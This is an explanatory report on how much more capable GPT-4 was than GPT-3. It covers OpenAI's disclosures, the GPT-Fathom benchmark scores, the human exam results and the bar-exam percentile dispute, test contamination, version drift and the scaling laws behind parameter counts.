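# How much more capable GPT-4 was than GPT-3, and why the difference is hard to measure

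## What were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what is known about how they were built?

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 was clearly the better model, but it is difficult to say how much better, partly because OpenAI changed several things at once between the two, and partly because it published a detailed account of how it built GPT-3 and almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

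### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how to change each parameter to make the prediction slightly more accurate, and adjusts them all by a tiny amount. It repeats this across hundreds of billions of tokens. The network's average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss (lower is better), and the total arithmetic used in training is its training compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

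This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. GPT-3 was a base model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, worked around this problem by writing the task into the prompt. They gave the model some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for it to complete in the same pattern. This is called few-shot prompting, and it does not change the model's parameters.

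Fine-tuning does change the parameters. It is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and the variety that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
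2. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. From the rankings (33,000 prompts) the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. This used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

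OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. They kept GPT-3's architecture, and the contractors preferred the outputs of even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.

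### From davinci to gpt-4-0314

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other people's software send text to a model and get text back. The full-size GPT-3 was called davinci in the API. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested davinci and its successors under the same conditions, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the older models, and reconstructed which model was developed from which.

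| Model | Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | Base model, pretrained mostly on web text |
| text-davinci-001 | early 2022 | Fine-tuning of davinci on human-written answers and on model outputs with top marks from human raters |
| code-davinci-002 (first of the GPT-3.5 series) | early 2022 | New base model, pretrained on a mixture of text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | early 2022 | The same kind of fine-tuning, applied to code-davinci-002 |
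| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) on top of text-davinci-002 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | Further tuning for conversation |
| gpt-4-0314 (GPT-4) | March 2023 | New model generation, with image input and RLHF |

The main jump in capability before GPT-4 came with code-davinci-002. Zheng and colleagues found that it did better than the GPT-3 models in every category they tested, and they suggest that adding code to the pretraining data improved its abilities generally, especially reasoning. That may be right, but OpenAI trained a new base model on newer text as well as code and did not publish the other differences, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the code.

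Few people noticed this break when it happened. OpenAI (2022) said in its ChatGPT launch post that the GPT-3.5 model behind the chatbot had finished training in early 2022. But the company did not mention GPT-3.5 publicly until around that launch, at the end of November (AIwire, 2022). For months, customers who called text-davinci-002 were using a GPT-3.5 model whose name resembled those of GPT-3 models. Some results that researchers published in 2022 as "GPT-3" may therefore have come from GPT-3.5.

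In its launch text for GPT-4, which TechPowerUp (2023) reprinted, OpenAI said it had rebuilt its training software over two years and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. It trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of that system, fixed the bugs it found, and then trained GPT-4. After that it spent six months on fine-tuning and safety work.

### Which GPT-3, and which GPT-4

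GPT-3 and GPT-4 are each names for more than one model. Brown and colleagues trained eight networks under the name GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The API offered four sizes, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives the smallest as roughly 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the largest. *The GPT-3 Family*, a commentator's catalogue, lists more than 50 models, including instruction-following, code and search versions. The model behind the name "davinci" also changed. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, a notice from July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would automatically redirect davinci requests to a replacement, davinci-002, from 4 January 2024, so a test run on "davinci" after that date measured a different model.

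The name GPT-4 also covers several versions. OpenAI issued dated versions in March, June and November 2023, and could change the one inside ChatGPT at any time without notice. The differences were sometimes large. Zheng and colleagues found that the score on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, fell from 82.2% for the March version to 68.7% for the June one, while the score on another test rose by nine points.

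This report compares davinci and gpt-4-0314, the first public versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the plain names "GPT-3" and "GPT-4" refer to those two models unless a longer name appears. Davinci is a base model, while gpt-4-0314 went through RLHF, so any gap between them reflects both better pretraining and fine-tuning that davinci never had. OpenAI also had a base version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for that base version on standard benchmarks, but for the RLHF version on human exams. Published "GPT-4" scores are therefore not all for the same model, even when they come from the same document.

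Both models are now gone from the public API. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retired models, lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci. OpenAI withdrew gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was due to follow on 23 October 2026. Anyone comparing the two models today has to rely mostly on tests run while they were still available.

### What OpenAI published

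For GPT-3, quite a lot. Brown and colleagues gave the number of parameters (175 billion, in 96 layers), the amount of text (300 billion tokens), the type of chip (Nvidia's V100) and the longest input the model could handle (2,048 tokens). They also gave the recipe for the data:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
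| WebText2 (pages that web links pointed to) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 (more books from the internet) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The researchers deliberately drew more often on the sources they thought better. As the last column shows, GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Filtering had already cut those pages from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team also tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but the paper reports that a bug left some in and that retraining would have cost too much.

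From these figures anyone can estimate the training compute. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The GPT-4 report does not give enough information for such a calculation. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a transformer (the same broad type of network as GPT-3), trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then refined with RLHF. Citing competition and safety, the company withheld any further details about the model's design, size, chips, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Several of the researchers described their methods to Fortune (2023) in general terms, but did not disclose the model's size, its data or the number of chips used.

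A few technical facts did get out. OpenAI disclosed that it had put part of the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's pretraining data on purpose, and portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, by accident. It also described how it had forecast GPT-4's loss before the run was over. The team trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

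$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the final loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $c$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The exponent $b$ is negative, so loss falls towards the floor as compute grows. The curve was fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it still accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. At least by this measure, there was no sudden jump between the smaller models and GPT-4. The published graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the actual amount from it.

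### The unconfirmed figures, and a false one

Figures for GPT-4 circulate anyway. An article on the technology site HackerNoon gives a typical set: about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 13 trillion tokens of training data, and a training run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The article presents these figures as public information, but OpenAI has not confirmed them, and they deserve no more trust than any other rumour.

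They are at least specific enough to check against each other. An A100 can perform at most $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At that rate, 25,000 of them would perform 6 to 7 × $10^{25}$ operations (FLOP) in 90 to 100 days. Large training runs usually achieve about a third to a half of the theoretical maximum, which would put GPT-4 at roughly 2 to 3 × $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about 60 to 110 times the compute of GPT-3.

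The rule of thumb above gives six operations times 1.8 trillion parameters times 13 trillion tokens, or $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, if every parameter is used on every token. That is about twice what the chips could have done at full speed. But the same article describes GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and the figures fit if a few hundred billion were active at a time. This consistency is mild evidence for the rumour, though someone inventing the numbers could have done the same arithmetic. If the rumour is true, GPT-4 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 in total but used perhaps twice as many on each token.

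The figure most people heard before GPT-4's launch, 100 trillion parameters, was much too high. In a 2021 interview Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, said he had gathered from OpenAI that the model would be about that size. In the months before the release, charts spread on social media showing GPT-3 as a small dot next to an enormous disc for GPT-4. The figure was easy to believe because earlier models in the series had grown so much. An article from December 2022, quoted in Virtualization Review (2023), traced the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and concluded that OpenAI believed in "the bigger, the better". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the 100 trillion figure in an interview in January 2023. He also complained about the expectations around the model, saying "We don't have an actual AGI" (artificial general intelligence,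 a machine with the full range of human abilities), a remark Fortune later quoted. A conventional network with 100 trillion parameters would have needed some 570 times GPT-3's compute just to train on the same 300 billion tokens.

### Why people still ask

People still measure newer models against this pair. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the argument was over whether it had improved on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. GPT-3 is also used as a baseline on its own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish about half the time. On its page for *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, the research group Epoch AI lists a time horizon of 9 seconds, beside a best score so far of 17 hours and 25 minutes. Anyone who calls a new model "another GPT-4-sized step" needs some idea of how big the first step was, and the obvious place to look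 is the tests that both models took.

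## How far apart do the two models score on the same tests?

Few researchers gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same tests in the same way. OpenAI published GPT-4's results beside those of GPT-3.5, the generation in between, and by then most outside groups had stopped testing GPT-3, which dated from 2020. The best evidence is GPT-Fathom, a suite of tests that Zheng and colleagues ran on both models. GPT-4 did better on all 24 measures. On the 23 that score correct answers, the median difference was 49 percentage points.

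Some of those points don't reflect greater knowledge or better reasoning. GPT-3 lost some because it was bad at giving answers in the required form, and GPT-4 probably gained some because it had been trained on similar questions.

### How GPT-Fathom worked

Published scores for language models are often hard to compare because testing methods differ. The prompt may include five solved examples or none, and the model may be allowed to write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought) or be asked to answer straight away. Existing league tables combined scores obtained with different methods, so Zheng and colleagues ran the models themselves and fixed one setting for each benchmark. Their suite covers seven categories: knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, multilingual tasks and safety. The prompt contained one solved example for most tests, five for MMLU, and four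 or eight for the mathematics tests, where the examples had the reasoning written out.

GPT-3's score depends most on how the tester marks multiple-choice questions. One method is to look up the probability the model assigns to each option and count the highest as its answer. Even a very weak model then scores about as well as random guessing. The other is to let the model write freely and have a program search the text for an answer, in which case a model that rambles can score zero. Zheng and colleagues used the second method, partly because companies usually withhold the probabilities and partly because the researchers thought the ability to follow instructions was worth testing.

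GPT-3 seems to have lost many points this way, or by picking letters more or less at random. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, it scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues had reported 78.1% for the same model, also with one example in the prompt, but they had compared the probabilities it gave to each ending. GPT-4 scored 92.4% in GPT-Fathom, so the gap is about 70 points if the ability to answer with a letter counts, and about 14 if it doesn't. Meta's LLaMA, another base model, had the same problem, scoring 47.8% in GPT-Fathom against the 84.2% that OpenAI quoted for it.

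### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The table gives ten of the 24 results, in per cent. The HumanEval score is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. DROP and TyDi QA give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

| Category | Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 61.5 | 92.3 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 34.3 | 83.7 |
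| Reasoning | BBH | 23 hard tasks from the BIG-bench collection | 39.1 | 84.9 |
| Comprehension | DROP | Questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 16.5 | 78.7 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Word problems for schoolchildren | 12.1 | 92.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | Problems from high-school competitions | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| Coding | HumanEval | Short Python functions, written from a description | 0.0 | 66.3 |
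| Multilingual | MGSM | GSM8K problems in ten languages | 2.4 | 82.2 |
| Multilingual | TyDi QA | Factual questions in 11 languages, with no text to consult | 5.7 | 31.3 |
| Safety | TruthfulQA | Questions with a popular but false answer | 21.4 | 79.5 |

The widest gaps, about 80 points, are on GSM8K, MGSM and MBPP. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, the score rose from 4.6% to 85.5%. These tasks take several steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 65% of the time will solve about 12% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 90%. This simplified example shows how a moderate improvement at each step can produce a much larger one in the final score.

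The gap is narrowest on tests where the model mainly has to recall a fact or guess a word. It is 23 points on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and 25 on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3 was already decent at both, and predicting the next word is what OpenAI had trained it to do. The gap is also narrow on TyDi QA, but that is because both models did badly.

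A narrow gap in points can still be a big improvement. GPT-3 got 38.5% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so no later model could have gained more than 38.5 points. GPT-4 gained 31, which removed four-fifths of the errors. On MATH and HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0.0%, the lowest possible score. A model that solves one problem in ten thousand and a model that could never solve any would both get that score, so these two tests show that they were too hard for GPT-3 but not by how much.

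Random guessing also scores about 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options. GPT-3 scored about 34%, which is what a model would get if it knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives 78% for GPT-4. This correction is rough, since a model that writes free text can fail to name any option, but it suggests that GPT-3 had very little knowledge that MMLU could detect.

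The GPT-4 scores seem fairly reliable. OpenAI published its own results on seven of the same benchmarks, and all of them are within three points of GPT-Fathom's. For example, OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K, while GPT-Fathom reported 83.7% and 92.1%. The agreement is more reassuring because OpenAI tested the base version and GPT-Fathom tested the RLHF version. Most of the uncertainty about the gap comes from GPT-3's scores.

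The choice of tests matters too. When Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it looked for benchmarks that people cited widely at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. That is reasonable for measuring how large the progress felt, but such a choice more or less guarantees a wide gap. MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and GSM8K all appeared after GPT-3, when researchers wanted tests that the models of the day could not pass. The five narrowest gaps in GPT-Fathom all come from benchmarks older than GPT-3. (Some old reading tests show wide gaps as well, so age is not the whole explanation.)

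The old tests are also no use for extending the comparison to newer models. Epoch AI points out that later OpenAI models reached 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval, which leaves almost no room for a newer model to score higher, a problem called saturation.

### The exams for humans

Most people heard about GPT-4's ability through exam results. OpenAI's technical report gave results for more than 30 exams, from law to wine tasting. It compared GPT-4 with the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT rather than with GPT-3, which leaves out much of the improvement. GPT-Fathom reports that code-davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model, had already gained 35 of the 49 points separating GPT-3 from GPT-4 on MMLU, and 48 of the 80 on GSM8K.

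OpenAI used recent past exams or bought practice exams. For most multiple-choice sections, it tested its prompts on one exam, then took the final score from a single run on a second exam. The model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. For the essays, OpenAI paid one or two outside graders experienced in marking such work. It then converted the scores into percentiles, which give the share of human candidates who scored lower.

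| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 (10th percentile) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE Verbal (out of 170) | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
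| US biology olympiad, semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 in some subjects and no higher in others. Its essays for the GRE and AP English Literature got the same grade as GPT-3.5's. On the AMC 10 it scored 30 marks, which was lower than GPT-3.5, but the difference amounts to one of the contest's 25 questions. Each question has five options, so a candidate guessing at random would also average 30.

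GPT-4 could see the pictures in the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-3.5 got only a tag with a meaningless file name. This advantage made little difference on most exams. Without pictures, GPT-4's LSAT score fell from 163 to 161 and its bar exam score stayed the same, but its score on the quantitative part of the GRE fell from the 80th percentile to the 62nd.

The difference between the two models looked smaller on ordinary requests. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API and showed people an answer from each model without telling them which was which. They preferred GPT-4's answer for 70.2% of the prompts. Both models can handle many everyday requests, so a test made up of such requests will never show a gap as wide as GSM8K's. The improvement was larger in other languages. OpenAI had MMLU machine-translated, and GPT-4 scored higher in most of the languages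 tested, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, than GPT-3.5 did in English.

### The dispute over the bar exam

GPT-4's most famous result, a bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers", was an outlier. GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points over its predecessor on that exam, compared with 48 on the LSAT, which tests related skills. The bar exam gain is also surprising because half of the marks are for written answers, and GPT-4's essays in other exams were no better than its predecessor's.

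The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, is scored out of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two longer practical exercises. A group including the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito gave the exam to GPT-4, which scored 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. That is one point below OpenAI's figure. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, lists scores of 75% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for the average human. These appear to be the shares of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

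The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it got the percentile it reported. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced the likely source to a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking it. On the most recent July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

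Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Official figures put their average score at 287.6. For the spread of scores, the calculation assumed a normal distribution (a bell curve) and used the pass rate in New York:

$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average, and $z$ is how many standard deviations apart they must be to produce the observed failure rate. The published percentiles imply a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore only 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

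| Compared with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, written half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | 90th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, instead of the 45th, but the 45th fits the other numbers better. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 candidates, about 69 pass, and GPT-4 outscores about 31 of them (62 minus the 31 who fail), or 45%.

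Martínez also checked the raw score. In 50 new runs of the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original study's 75.7%. The marks for the written half are more doubtful. Official examiners work from a detailed marking guide, train together and do not know whose paper they are reading. Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's answers themselves by comparing them with good answers from Maryland whose marks were unpublished, and they did not at first hide which answers were GPT-4's.

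The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 Reuters story in VnExpress. Martínez seems clearly right about the comparison group, at least, since there is no good reason to rank a model against people most of whom recently failed the exam. But the correction barely changes the gap between the models. GPT-3.5 is at or near the bottom in every row of the table, and GPT-4 answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5.

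### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A model's training data may include the test questions, or even the answers. This is called contamination, and on several of these benchmarks it could have helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3, because MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and GSM8K were published after OpenAI trained GPT-3.

The clearest evidence that GPT-4 memorised some problems comes from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from the site, and it solved all 10 from before 2021 but none of the 10 recent ones. If both sets had been equally hard for the model, a split this clean would have occurred by chance about once in 185,000 tries. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tested problems from different weeks of 2021. They reported in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that GPT-4 regularly solved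 easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. Given only a problem's title, the model could also produce a link to the contest it came from.

None of this affects OpenAI's published Codeforces rating. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the company used recent contests and that GPT-4 did very badly on them. The worry is about the other tests, whose questions can't easily be sorted by date.

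OpenAI checked for contamination by removing spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random 50-character strings from it and searching the pretraining data for them. If any of the three appeared, the question was flagged. OpenAI then scored the exam again without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two results.

The search for test questions in GPT-4's training data flagged 39% of the LSAT, 73% of AP US History, all of GRE Writing and none of the bar exam. Removing the flagged questions hardly changed the scores, which rose about as often as they fell. In the LSAT's multiple-choice sections, GPT-4 got 84% of the unflagged questions right and only 64% of the flagged ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The search didn't cover the answers, so it may often have found a well-known reading passage without its solutions. On HumanEval, a quarter of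 the problems were flagged, and GPT-4 still solved 65.6% of the rest, while GPT-3 had solved none of the HumanEval problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question if someone had changed its names and numbers. That is a fair criticism. OpenAI also did not check the data it used for RLHF, though it thought that set was too small to contain many exam questions. But memorisation of exact answers can't easily explain the widest gaps. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found, in experiments with models trained on test questions, that long solutions are exponentially harder to memorise than short ones. A GSM8K answer with its reasoning written out takes several sentences and a HumanEval answer is a whole function, while an MMLU answer can be a single letter.

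Four rows of the GPT-Fathom table (BBH, GSM8K, MATH and MGSM) are harder to interpret because GPT-4's pretraining data contained related material. BBH is a selection from BIG-bench, which OpenAI left out of its own results after finding parts of it in that data. OpenAI also deliberately added practice problems from GSM8K and MATH. It searched for the GSM8K test questions and flagged only about 1% of them, but it still advises readers to treat the GSM8K score as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". GPT-3 had no such preparation, so its 12.1% on GSM8K and GPT-4's 92.1% do not measure quite the same thing. The same is true of the scores on MATH, and on MGSM, whose problems come from GSM8K.

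### Practice at the kind of question

GPT-4's preparation for GSM8K is one example of a model practising a type of question without necessarily having seen the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied such models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they do not consider this cheating. Developers increasingly put questions and answers into pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, and both make a model better at the format of a test.

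To find out how much this matters, they took 56 base models, none of them OpenAI's, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is its training compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at $r$ until the logarithm of compute reaches a threshold $c_e$, and then rises at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The important term is $\theta$, the number of points by which newer models outscore older ones with the same compute, which was 7 on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

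Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models' lead had nearly disappeared, because the older models had improved a lot, in some cases from scores no better than guessing, while the newer ones had improved little.

Another experiment showed the effect of format more clearly. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions so that the model had to pick a letter, a lead appeared. When they removed the letters from MMLU, the lead disappeared. The newer models' lead came mostly from being better at multiple choice, and not necessarily from knowing more.

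GPT-3 is older than the models in this study and probably had even less practice, so its scores in GPT-Fathom likely understate what it could have done after some preparation. OpenAI's own first round of fine-tuning raised davinci's MMLU score from 34.3% to 46.7%, though it was not aimed at that test. But practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Subtracting the leads that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured would still leave 42 points on MMLU and 61 on GSM8K. They also compared models with equal compute, and even after the extra practice, models with more compute did better. By any plausible estimate, GPT-4 had far more compute than GPT-3.

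*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) suggests that practice can have a larger effect than this. Wang and Heckel prepared models for a test without a separate training set. They first used reinforcement learning on a single solved question to teach the format. Then they had the model answer the test questions many times and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer, without showing it the correct answers. They did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family and with several versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Before the preparation, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterward, nearly all of that lead was gone, although one version that had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model kept an advantage.

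This is a reason for caution when comparing any base model, such as davinci, with a fine-tuned one, such as gpt-4-0314. It doesn't directly estimate the gap between those two, because Wang and Heckel's models all came from the same base and GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not. The method might not have worked on GPT-3, because a model's most common answer is a useful guide only if the model is sometimes right, and davinci scored zero on MATH. Outside researchers can no longer test this because davinci has been withdrawn.

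### The same model name, three months apart

GPT-4's MGSM score fell after the June 2023 update, and so did other scores. Zheng and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the whole suite.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.7 | 87.2 | 39.1 | 53.7 |
| LAMBADA | 78.6 | 87.8 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
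| MMLU | 83.7 | 81.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.1 | 92.1 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| MGSM | 82.2 | 68.7 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| MATH | 38.6 | 34.9 | 32.0 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval | 66.3 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 80.0 |

Some abilities improved between model versions while others declined, a pattern Zheng and colleagues call a seesaw. GPT-3.5 Turbo got much better at programming but lost more than half of its score on MATH. OpenAI has acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks even when it improves on most measures.

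Between March and June, GPT-4's score on GSM8K did not change, but its score on MGSM, which has the same kind of problems in other languages, fell by 13.5 points. A change in how the model handled those languages, or in how it set out its answers in them, is a more likely cause than a decline in mathematical ability. GPT-Fathom extracts answers from free text, so a change of style can lower the score even if the model's ability is the same.

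ChatGPT used yet another version of GPT-4, which solved 84.8% of the HumanEval problems in September 2023, while the June version in the API solved 66.4%. Such differences hardly matter on MGSM, where GPT-3 scored 2.4% and both versions of GPT-4 scored far higher. They do matter when the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is narrower. On LAMBADA, for example, GPT-4 led by 25 points in March and 34 in June.

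## Why did parameter count stop being a reliable guide to capability?

In 2020, a language model's parameter count was a fairly good guide to its capability because size was the main difference between models. Laboratories used nearly the same design and trained on about the same amount of text. Both the design and the amount of text later changed, and by 2025 a model with 1/300 as many parameters as GPT-3 could beat it on exam questions.

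### Why size was a good guide in 2020

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. As long as a network had plenty of text to learn from, its loss followed a smooth curve:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a much narrower network with 48 layers.

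The curve only holds if the network has enough text and training time, and Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for both. But they concluded that extra compute should go mostly into size. They estimated that the best use of ten times the compute was a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

Other laboratories built their models accordingly. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion. Because the amount of text barely varied, ranking these models by size gave nearly the same order as ranking them by training compute.

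In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Sam Altman said the focus on parameter count reminded him of "the gigahertz race in chips", according to VentureBeat. Chipmakers in the 1990s advertised clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The comparison is a good one because a faster clock makes a chip faster than others of the same design, but a newer design can do more work in each cycle and be faster even with a slower clock.

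Fortune (2023) reported that Altman predicted at the same event that the era of giant models was ending. He had reasons to play down size, since OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's size secret and large models are expensive. But a competitor, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, also told VentureBeat that the field may have made models "larger than necessary". The Decoder quotes Altman saying at Stanford, some time later, that the data clearly supports more scaling. This is compatible with his prediction, because a company can scale up the text and the compute without adding many parameters.

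### Chinchilla

The best evidence that models had become too large for their training came from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 networks, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

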